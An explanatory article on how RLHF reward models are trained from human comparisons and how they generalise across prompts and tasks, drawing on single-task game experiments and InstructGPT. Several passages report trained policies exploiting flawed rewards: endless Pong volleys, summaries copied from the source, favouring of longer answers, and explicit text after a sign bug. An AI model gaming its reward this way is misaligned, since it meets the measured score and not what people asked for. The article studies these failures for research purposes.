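# How reward models generalise across tasks, and their role as a shared training objective for language models

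## How a reward is learned from comparisons

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers fit it to human judgments about which of two answers is better, then train the language model to write answers that get high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It helped make ChatGPT successful, and developers still use it to turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

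A language model continues a piece of text, the prompt, one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the continuation is its answer. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes to receive more reward. The system picks its actions using a policy, which is a function from situations to probabilities over actions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is the language model, the situation is a prompt $x$, and a whole answer $y$ counts as a single action.

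A program can compute the reward for chess, but nobody knows how to write one that scores a letter of condolence. People can recognise a good letter, but having them read every answer during training would cost far too much. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected 60,000 human judgments for summarisation. They used these to train a reward model, which then scored the two million prompt–answer pairs used in policy training.

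### The three training steps

The standard recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, who used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and developers train a pretrained language model to imitate these demonstrations.
2. The resulting model writes several answers to the same prompt, people mark which ones they prefer, and developers train a reward model to predict those preferences.
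3. The language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. This step needs prompts but no human labels.

Developers can repeat the second and third steps, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's answers.

The reward model is a converted language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual design, in which developers add a small linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into one number. The rest of the network keeps what it learned from pretraining on text, so it can process a legal question or a limerick before it is trained on any comparisons.

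RLHF is now only one part of this later training. Lambert also lists imitation of demonstrations and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a rule or test, such as checking the final answer to a sum. Learned reward models matter most for tasks where no such rule or test exists.

### From votes to scores

Why ask for comparisons and not marks out of ten? In early experiments Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, while comparisons turned out almost as useful in synthetic tests. Comparisons then need converting into scores, and the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden positive strength $p$, and that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives

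$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Put differently, the log odds of preferring one answer equal the difference between the two rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

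To train the network, developers minimise the following loss, averaged over all comparisons, with $y_w$ the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ the other one:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other answer and large when it scores below. The procedure is logistic regression on reward differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, with a very large network producing the rewards.

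Suppose 100 judges compare answers A and B to one prompt, and 75 prefer A. Let $d$ be the reward for A minus the reward for B. The average loss is $-0.75\log\sigma(d) - 0.25\log(1-\sigma(d))$, which is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.75$. The fitted value of $d$ is therefore $\log(0.75/0.25) = \log 3$, or about 1.10. With 90 votes for A it would be about 2.20, and with 55 votes about 0.20. If all 100 judges chose A, the loss would keep falling as $d$ grew, and only limits on training would stop $d$ from growing.

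Reward differences therefore measure how much judges agree. A slight improvement that every judge notices can produce a larger difference than a major improvement that half the judges miss.

In real datasets, hardly any pair gets 100 judges. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to several labelers. The 75% in the example therefore has to come from pooling votes across similar answers. The network gives similar answers similar scores, and the loss pulls those scores towards the overall pattern of votes, so the network is already generalising within the training data.

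The Bradley–Terry model is convenient, but people do not quite behave as it assumes. It implies that judges stop making mistakes once the gap between two answers is wide enough. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this, so they included a 10% chance that the judge responds at random. Circular preferences are a worse problem. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry reward can match the preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on which answers were compared. Two teams with identical judges and prompts could therefore end up with different reward models because their language models had written different answers.

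### Training the policy on the score

In the third step developers look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from the first step. The divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

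Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for using the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied and coherent. Without it, a policy trained on a reward for positive sentiment drifts into incoherent text. The penalty also keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model was trained on.

How strong is the pull of the reward? Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a paper that introduces a way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model, derive the exact optimum:

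$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Take answers A and B again, with their reward difference of 1.10, and suppose the reference model writes each equally often. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy writes A three times as often as B, the same ratio as the judges' votes. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default value in Rafailov and colleagues' own experiments, the ratio is $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1. Training in practice stops well short of the optimum, but the arithmetic explains why errors in the reward matter so much. At that setting, a mistake of 0.5 in one answer's score multiplies its odds by about 150.

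Ouyang and colleagues describe their training setup as a "bandit environment". The name comes from the one-armed bandit, a slot machine: pull once, collect once. In most reinforcement learning an action changes what happens next, as a chess move changes the board. Here the system draws a prompt from a dataset, the policy answers, the reward model returns a score, and the episode is over. The answer has no influence on the next prompt. Because the policy sees the prompt before it acts, the technical term is a contextual bandit. (Developers can also treat a long conversation as a series of linked steps, as Lambert notes, but the one-step version is standard.)

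So the objective is an average over many separate one-step problems. One policy network has to answer all of them, and one reward network has to score all the answers. This can be compared to meta-reinforcement learning, which means training on a range of tasks to do well on new ones.

### What comparisons leave open

Every comparison sets two answers to the same prompt against each other. Now take a reward model and add some amount $c(x)$ to all its scores for prompt $x$, with a different amount for every prompt if you like. The difference between two answers becomes

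$$\big(r(x,y_1) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + c(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine only the differences between their scores, because adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. For example, if two poems score 2.0 and 0.9 and two proofs score 5.0 and 3.9, the model would fit the data equally well if the poems scored 102.0 and 100.9. These comparisons therefore cannot establish that the worse proof is better than the better poem.

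Adding a function of the prompt, $c(x)$, to the reward does no harm to policy training in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the optimal policy stays the same, because the factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ appears in both the policy's numerator and its normalising constant $Z(x)$, and cancels. Developers still tend to normalise the scores, because differences in score level between prompts make the training signal noisier.

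The levels do matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to keep the best 30% of a large pool of answers as training data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this with six reward models on 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each. From every score, they subtracted the model's average score for other, separately generated answers to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. For all six models, the answers selected with the adjusted scores were worse than those selected with the original scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4. Selection on the original scores had beaten random choice by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points.

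This result is slightly odd because removing the levels should have done no harm if they were arbitrary, yet the two largest drops came from models trained only on pairwise comparisons. The most likely explanation is that a single network computes all the scores, so features that mark a good answer to one prompt also raise the scores on other prompts, and the levels pick up information that the training loss does not require.

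Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched pairs of reward models. In each pair, one model's training objective had an extra term tying each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with this term selected answers rated 0.12 points higher than the other model's, although it was slightly worse at ranking answers within a prompt (75.3% of pairs correct against 76.1%). A benchmark that only tests rankings within prompts would therefore have favoured the model that selected lower-rated answers.

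### Requests nobody has judged

Here, a task is what a prompt asks for together with the standard by which people judge answers to it. The prompt usually states the request but not the standard. Ouyang and colleagues give the example "Write a story about a wise frog", and point out that a user can make the same request indirectly, by supplying two frog stories as examples or by writing the opening of one. Their labelers had to infer what the user wanted and also weigh whether an answer was truthful or harmful, which a user asking for a frog story would be unlikely to mention. The reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so if two people send the same prompt but want different things, it gives the same answer the same score for both.

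Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, define two ways that the data a reward model scores can differ from the comparisons it was trained on. Under prompt shift, the prompts differ, as when a model trained on summaries of Reddit posts has to score summaries of news articles. Under response shift, the prompts are of the same kind but the answers come from a different source, such as another language model. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, produced each shift separately by translating only the prompts, or only the answers, out of English.

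A developer could in theory avoid prompt shift by collecting comparisons on every kind of request. Response shift is harder to avoid because policy training causes it. The comparisons cover answers from an earlier model, and the third step is meant to change what the model writes. Fresh comparisons on the new answers help until further training changes the answers again.

For a prompt outside the comparisons, the loss does not directly constrain either the overall level of the scores or the differences between answers. The scores depend on how the network generalises from the comparisons it was trained on. To score an answer to a new prompt well, a reward model must identify the standard that applies and detect whether the answer meets it. For example, a network trained on comparisons between frog stories might learn that people prefer vivid detail. That would be useless or even misleading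 for scoring answers to a question about a drug dose, which requires some knowledge of the right dose.

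## One reward model for one task: games, robots and early text experiments

In early work on reward learning, each reward model judged a single task, so it did not have to deal with unfamiliar requests. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and agents that played Atari video games, using a separate reward model for each robot and each game.

### Votes on two-second clips

The system ran three processes in parallel. In the first, a policy acted in the game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more predicted reward. The second showed a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour, and the person picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to judge. The third kept refitting the reward model to these judgements.

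A game unfolds over many steps, so the reward model scored every moment, and the score of a clip was the sum over its moments:

$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(o^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t r(o^2_t,a^2_t)\Big).$$

Here $o_t$ is what the policy observed at moment $t$ and $a_t$ is what it did. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to sums of rewards. Each vote covers a whole clip, so the network has to learn from many votes which moments led to them.

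Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks, each on a different random resample of the votes, and averaged their normalised outputs. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs people would compare. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent people the ones for which the three networks' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

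People needed three to five seconds per vote. With 700 votes on each of eight robot tasks, policies trained on the votes performed almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. With 5,500 votes on each of seven Atari games, most policies improved substantially, but the one for Qbert never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, the policy trained on human votes did better than the one trained on the real score. An untrained policy driving at random rarely overtakes a car and so rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking one.

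In the best-known result, a one-legged simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, without a hand-written reward function. It learned from 900 votes, which took the researchers less than an hour to give.

These successes required few votes partly because the tasks were simple. The true rewards for the robot tasks were at most quadratic functions of the inputs, and a network with two layers of 64 units was enough to learn them. Seven hundred votes would achieve less on a more complex task, such as writing letters of condolence.

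### The votes defined the task

The reward model received observations and actions, which for Atari meant the last four frames of the screen, but no description of the task. Christiano and colleagues also removed clues to the goal from the environment by blacking out the score on the screen and hiding the end of each episode, since ending an episode when the robot falls over would reveal that falling is bad.

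The people voting got a one- or two-sentence description of the task. For Hopper, contractors had to prefer clips in which the robot moved to the right. For the backflip, the researchers voted for flips. Both tasks used the same robot and inputs, and only the votes differed.

Enduro is an even clearer example. Contractors had to reward overtaking in the normal version, but in what the instructions called "even mode" they had to prefer the clip in which the car neither passed others nor let them pass. After about 1,300 of these votes, the policy stayed almost exactly level with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this behaviour. Reward models for the two versions could therefore correctly give opposite scores to the same frame of one car passing another.

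The standard of judgment was in the network's weights. To change the task, someone had to collect new votes and train again.

### Why the votes had to keep coming

Christiano and colleagues also ran an experiment in which all the votes came from the start of training. A program with access to the true score cast the votes, so human error played no part, but the policies still did badly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to win any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence over and over.

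A toy version shows how this can happen. Suppose the Pong reward model has only two numbers to learn, $a$ and $b$, and gives a clip with $w$ points won and $l$ points lost the score $aw - bl$. The difference between two clips is

$$a(w_1 - w_2) - b(l_1 - l_2).$$

An untrained player almost never wins a point. If none of the early clips contains a won point, the first term is zero in every comparison, and the votes contain no information about $a$. A penalty on large weights, which the real system had, then pulls $a$ to zero. Any clip without a lost point now gets a perfect score, even if it shows an endless volley. The real network read pixels and had no separate weights like $a$, but the researchers gave a similar explanation, that it had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips.

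A single later vote for a won point over a volley would bring $a$ back into the loss and push it up. Fresh votes can therefore repair this kind of reward model. Training moves the policy towards behaviour that the reward model overrates, that behaviour appears in the next batch of clips, and people vote against it. But the policy has to win a point by accident before anyone can vote for one.

Repairing the reward model is much easier when there is only one task. Every new vote gives evidence about the same standard, and the model only needs to be right about the situations the policy currently reaches, which vary little in Pong. For Atari, the system trained on only the latest 3,000 votes so that new ones kept their influence. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 votes cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

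### The first text tasks

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, still with a separate reward model for each task. The four tasks were continuing a book passage in a cheerful tone, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles.

For the two style tasks, the policy read 32 to 64 tokens and added 24 more. Labelers saw four continuations and chose the best. They preferred the policy trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original language model on 86% of passages for descriptiveness and 88% for sentiment. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear further gain.

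Both style tasks took their passages from the same collection of books, and the reward model couldn't tell from a passage whether to look for cheerfulness or physical detail. As in Enduro, it had to learn the task from the labelers' votes. Labelers on the sentiment task had instructions to mark down sexually explicit text, however positive it was, and the reward model learned this from their votes too. One night a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the text fluent, and by morning the policy was writing only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent.

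Ziegler and colleagues also tested a reward from a neighbouring task. They took a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its output as the reward for another policy. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices to this one in 77% of cases. Praise for a product evidently differs from a happy turn in a story, even though people would call both "positive sentiment".

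### Online and offline collection

The Pong experiment raised the practical question of whether people have to keep judging outputs throughout training when the task is text. Ziegler and colleagues compared two arrangements. In offline collection, labelers judge only the original language model's outputs, before policy training starts. In online collection, they keep judging the current policy's outputs while developers periodically retrain the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues retrained it 19 more times in each online run.

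Online data collection made no difference on the style tasks. Labelers split 50–50 between the two policies on sentiment and 52–48 on descriptiveness. For summaries, with 60,000 labels used to train each policy, they preferred the online policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.) The size of this gap is uncertain because results vary a lot between training runs, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the runs with human labels. They suggest that the tasks differ because style needs very little data, since a pretrained language model can learn to recognise sentiment from a few examples. If so, the original model's outputs were enough to train the reward model for style.

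The bigger problem with the summaries, which online collection did not fix, was that the policies became what the paper calls "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers preferred the results to human-written summaries on 96% of posts and 84% of articles. They liked the output of a crude program, which copied the first three sentences, even more.

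Copying keeps summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying policy were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were just checking for copied sentences because it was quick. Online collection made this harder to catch, because a careless labeler's votes could reach the reward model before anyone noticed. Fresh votes can therefore correct a reward model that has drifted away from what labelers choose, but they can't correct for labelers choosing badly.

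As a compromise, the researchers recommended collecting the votes in batches and freezing the reward model while the policy trains. This leaves time to check the labels between rounds.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a second attempt at summarisation, with larger models. The team collected votes in batches and trained and supervised its labellers much more closely. The human votes and policy training used only Reddit posts, although the pretraining data included news articles.

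The policies then summarised news articles without any further training. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries an average of 5.25 and the human-written ones 5.54, but the policy's summaries were little more than half as long. OpenAI reports that, after a correction for length, the policy's summaries were rated higher. The human summaries were also a weak standard, since copying an article's first three sentences scored 6.23. Still, a similar model that had only imitated Reddit summaries scored 4.41, so some of the improvement from training on the learned reward carried over to news.

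That result is about the policy. The reward model never had to score a news summary while the policy was training. The team did test this separately, by checking how often the reward model and other judges picked the same summary as a labeler:

| Judge | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| Rule: pick the longer summary | 56.9% | 62.4% |

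On both Reddit and news, the reward model agreed with labelers about as often as they agreed with each other, even though its training included no votes on news summaries. But the news test does little to distinguish a good reward model from a mediocre one, because a rule that only counts length did nearly as well. The reward model's lead over that rule fell from about 13 percentage points on Reddit to about 4 on news. The reward model was not just measuring length, because it picked the longer news summary in only 64.7% of pairs.

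About two thirds of the Reddit posts in the training data were about relationships, and people who write such posts usually want advice. In a smaller test, the team took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end of the human-written summaries. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary higher than the original about 66% of the time, compared with about 25% for a model with 6.7 billion parameters.

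The smaller model had probably learned that good summaries include a plea for advice, which was true of most of its training data. But labelers were instructed to favour summaries that serve the same purpose as the post. So even summarising Reddit posts is not quite one task, and a reward model can learn what good answers usually contain without learning why people liked them.

### A failure with one rater

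Training a reward model on one narrow task does not guarantee success. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern adapted Ziegler and colleagues' released code to folk tunes written as text. The experiment ran from November 2019 to January 2020. Gwern was the only human rater, so there were no disagreements between labelers to average out.

The first obstacle was a rule left over from an earlier task, which gave a fixed score of −1 to any text without a full stop in the expected place. The rule was a rough test for complete English sentences. Most folk tunes in this notation have no full stops, so every tune scored −1 until Gwern found the rule and removed it.

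About 23 rounds of training and rating followed. Gwern rated roughly 7,400 pairs by hand, which took more than 40 hours. The policy kept collapsing into tunes that repeated one note or one short figure to the end. Rating the bad tunes and retraining did not stop this, and neither did a blacklist of bad patterns or a stronger KL penalty. In a final blind comparison, the trained policy's tunes won 93 of 210 contests (44%) against those of the model it had started from, which gave no evidence of improvement.

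Gwern mainly suspected that there were too few ratings, given that Ziegler and colleagues had used 60,000 for summaries. The pairs were also less informative than two continuations of the same passage, because unrelated tunes can differ in many ways and a single vote does not show which difference mattered. Automatic ratings may also have outweighed the human ones. Software had marked broken tunes as losers in about 18,000 further comparisons, which may have taught the reward model more about faulty notation than about music.

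These explanations are guesses, since Gwern did not test them separately. But the failure does qualify the lesson from Pong, because new votes only help if the reward model generalises from one batch to the next. In Pong, a few votes on won points could correct the reward everywhere, since a won point looks much the same each time. Gwern's small reward model apparently never learned that exact repetition is bad in general. It could learn to give low scores to the repetitive tunes it had seen, but the policy would then produce different repetitive tunes.

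### What a single task does not require

None of these reward models had to identify the task they scored, because the developers fixed the task when they chose which votes to train on.

Suppose someone had pooled the two sets of Enduro votes and trained one reward model on all of them. In one clip the car overtakes three rivals, and in another it keeps level with the traffic. Everyone voting on the normal game prefers the first clip, and everyone voting on even mode prefers the second. With equal numbers of votes, the best-fitting difference in reward is $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$, so the reward model would give both clips the same reward even though every voter had a clear preference. More votes would not help, because both groups are right about their own task.

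One network can satisfy both groups only if its input shows which task it is judging. A screenshot of Enduro does not show this, but a written request usually does. InstructGPT's reward model depended on that when it learned from comparisons on many kinds of request at once.

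## One reward model for every kind of request: InstructGPT

InstructGPT used one reward model to score stories, translations, shopping lists and answers to trivia questions. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers of OpenAI's API, a commercial service for sending requests to its language models. The customers had typed them into a test page called the Playground, which displayed a notice that OpenAI could use their data for training. Labelers wrote the rest, because the team needed instructions to train on before it had a model that people would send instructions to.

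Contractors sorted the customer prompts in the reward model's data into ten kinds of use. The researchers made up the example prompts to resemble real requests.

| Use | Share | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | An advertisement aimed at parents |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Ten science fiction books to read next |
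| Chat | 8.4% | A conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | A translation into Spanish |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | A summary for a second-grader |
| Classification | 3.5% | A rating of how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | The moral of a story in the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9% | All the place names in an article |

### Rankings of four to nine answers

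The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from labelers. For each prompt, a labeler ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt gave 6 to 36. The full set therefore had roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the team dropped the ties.

These comparisons are not independent, since in a ranking of nine answers, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset and trained on it once, the reward model overfitted, fitting the training data at the expense of accuracy on new prompts. Each of the nine answers appears in eight comparisons, so a single pass could use the same answer in eight separate updates. Even when the team avoided this repetition, training on the whole dataset more than once quickly made the model's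 predictions worse.

Ouyang and colleagues solved this by treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single training example and averaging the Bradley–Terry loss over them. The network scores each answer once and reuses the score in every comparison, so nine answers take nine passes instead of 36. They report much better accuracy on prompts kept out of training.

Averaging also means that a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four. How much the reward model could learn about each kind of request therefore depended more on the number of prompts than on the number of comparisons. If the training prompts followed the shares in the table, customers supplied about 1,100 summarisation prompts and 500 extraction prompts. Ziegler and colleagues had used 60,000 judgments for summarisation alone. With so few examples of the rarer uses, the reward model had to rely on what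 it had learned from other requests and from pretraining.

The team used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the largest of which was about 29 times the size of the reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable and policy training would have required much more compute.

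### New prompts and new answers

Policy training used a separate list of 31,144 customer prompts, with no human labels attached. That does not mean that all of these prompts were new to the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many prompts the two lists share, but their appendix gives the average number of prompts per customer, from which one can estimate the number of customers:

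- For training, about $26{,}584/5.35 \approx 4{,}970$ customers supplied the reward model's prompts and $31{,}144/6.01 \approx 5{,}180$ supplied the policy's.
- For validation, the same calculation gives about 515 and 513 customers.

The numbers are so close that both lists seem to have come from the same pool of customers, and many prompts may be on both. But the policy's list has 4,560 more prompts than the customers' part of the reward model's list, so at least that many of the policy's prompts (15%) had no comparisons in the reward model's training set. The two lists had a similar mix of uses, so the prompt shift during policy training was probably mild.

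The answers changed more. A training run had 256,000 episodes, so the policy answered each prompt about eight times. Most of the comparisons used answers from models that only imitated demonstrations, and a smaller number used answers from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. The policy's answers therefore moved further from those in the comparisons as training went on.

Some kinds of request barely appeared in the comparisons. A language classifier marked 96% of the prompts as English, and the team thought the true share could be 99% or more. The rest were in at least 20 other languages. Code was also rare. The team generally told labelers to skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge the answers, which would have made comparisons for code and foreign languages even rarer.

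### When a mixture forces the model to use the prompt

Pooling comparisons from many tasks does not by itself teach a reward model to apply a different standard to each task. Suppose every prompt asks for either a story or a summary, and the judges, who never make mistakes, always prefer the longer of two stories and the shorter of two summaries. A reward model that ignores the prompt and always gives the longer answer the higher score would agree with the judges on every pair of stories and disagree on every pair of summaries.

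This rule gets 50% of comparisons right if half are between stories, the same as chance, and 80% right if 80% are. The table also gives the lowest Bradley–Terry loss that a reward model can reach using only which answer is longer. A reward model that also uses the prompt can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

| Share of stories | Accuracy of "longer is better" | Lowest loss without the prompt |
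|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.29 |

The last row uses the ratio of generation to summarisation prompts in InstructGPT's data, assuming that every generation prompt asks for a story. Training encourages the network to distinguish stories from summaries only to the extent that doing so lowers the loss. In the last row, the reduction in loss is less than half of what it is for an even mix.

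So a diverse mix of requests doesn't force the reward model to use the prompt unless shortcuts predict people's preferences poorly across that mix. If a developer added a thousand new kinds of request and people preferred longer answers to all of them, favouring longer answers would become a more reliable shortcut.

An accuracy of 80% also doesn't show that the rule is right about every story but wrong about every summary. A policy trained on the rule's scores would therefore write the longest summaries it could.

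Noisy labels make the shortcut harder to train away. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Suppose the judges in the toy example follow their own standard 75% of the time and otherwise pick the wrong answer. On the 80/20 mix, a perfect reward model now matches 75% of the votes, and the length rule matches $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 65\%$. The gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10.

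It isn't enough for the prompt to affect the score, either. Suppose the reward is a sum of one part that depends on the prompt and another that depends on the answer, $r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y)$. Like any amount added to all the scores for one prompt, $a(x)$ cancels in every comparison, so the model would still apply one standard to stories and summaries. The prompt has to change how the answer's features count. The simplest reward that works is

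$$r(x,y) = s(x)\,\ell(y),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length and $s(x)$ is $+1$ for a story and $-1$ for a summary.

What about a request for a headline? No comparison in the toy data sets the value of $s$ for headlines, so it depends on whether the network treats a headline as something like a summary. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses this kind of transfer for a reward model that computes its score with a linear layer on top of the network's internal representation $h$. If the representation stays fixed, one training step on a comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$ changes the score of some unseen prompt $\bar{x}$ and answer $\bar{y}$ in proportion to

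$$\big\langle h(\bar{x},\bar{y}),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l) \big\rangle.$$

The brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point in the same direction. A vote for a short summary over a long one will therefore raise the score of a short headline if the headline's representation points in a similar direction to the difference between the short summary's representation and the long one's. The network gets these representations mostly from pretraining. The paper's experiments trained the whole network, including the representations, and the conclusions still held.

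### Do real reward models use the prompt?

InstructGPT's reward model was never given a test like the toy example, but newer reward models have been given a similar one. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models answer each of 1,097 requests in four different styles. For each request, the models then wrote four prompts that were more specific, each of which made a different answer the right one. When the request was to define armed robbery, one prompt was for a precise legal definition, which made a terse, formal answer right. Another was for an explanation to use in a teenagers' safety workshop, which made a chatty answer right.

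A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the same four answers in the same order every time. Across four prompts, each with a different right answer, it would get 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 of the 12 comparisons right, or 50%, and put the right answer first once, or 25% of the time. The best results among the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on picking the right answer out of four.

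Current reward models evidently use the prompt, but far from reliably. The model that scored best on pairs ranked the four answers identically across all three phrasings of the same prompt only 58% of the time. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, since language models wrote the prompts and a prompt may not always single out the intended answer. The answers also differ only in style, which is a small part of what people care about.

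In mathematics, by contrast, a reward model can keep most of its benefit when the question is deleted. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had reward models score solutions without the question. In one experiment, a language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and a reward model chose one. Averaged over four sets of problems, the chosen solution was correct 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for the language model by itself.

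In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, changing the numbers in the question altered the scores more than deleting the question did, which suggests that these reward models don't ignore it. This is probably because a worked solution usually repeats the important parts of the problem, so a reward model can identify a bad argument without seeing the question, and can also detect when the question and solution don't match. Judging an answer without the question works for arithmetic but would fail for the two definitions of armed robbery, where both answers are coherent and only the prompt determines which is better.

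For general requests, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction. The correlation between a reward model's average score for a prompt and the average human rating was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, and between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The prompt clearly matters here, although this test measures differences in average score between prompts, not the choice between two answers to the same prompt.

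If the data don't penalise shortcuts enough, developers can change the loss. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the answer alone. A large reconstruction error suggests that the answer has little to do with the request. During reward model training, comparisons count for more when the preferred answer has the smaller error, and less otherwise. This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.22% to 86.83%.

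Staying on topic is not the right standard for every request. The decoder can rate a good refusal of a dangerous request as off-topic and a harmful answer as relevant. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the adjustment off when the preferred answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than a set threshold.

### Evidence about InstructGPT's reward model

Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so no customer with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test sets. This is stricter than splitting prompts at random, because one customer may send dozens of variations on the same request. But different customers often want the same sort of thing, such as an advertisement for a product, so a new customer's prompt may still ask for a task the reward model was trained on. The team did not directly test whether the reward model generalises across tasks,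 which would have meant leaving out a whole kind of use, for example by training it without any summarisation prompts and then testing it on summaries.

They did test whether the reward model generalises to other people. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained on the comparisons of four groups, and tested on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been left out once. The reward models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. (An appendix attaches the two figures to the wrong groups, apparently by mistake.)

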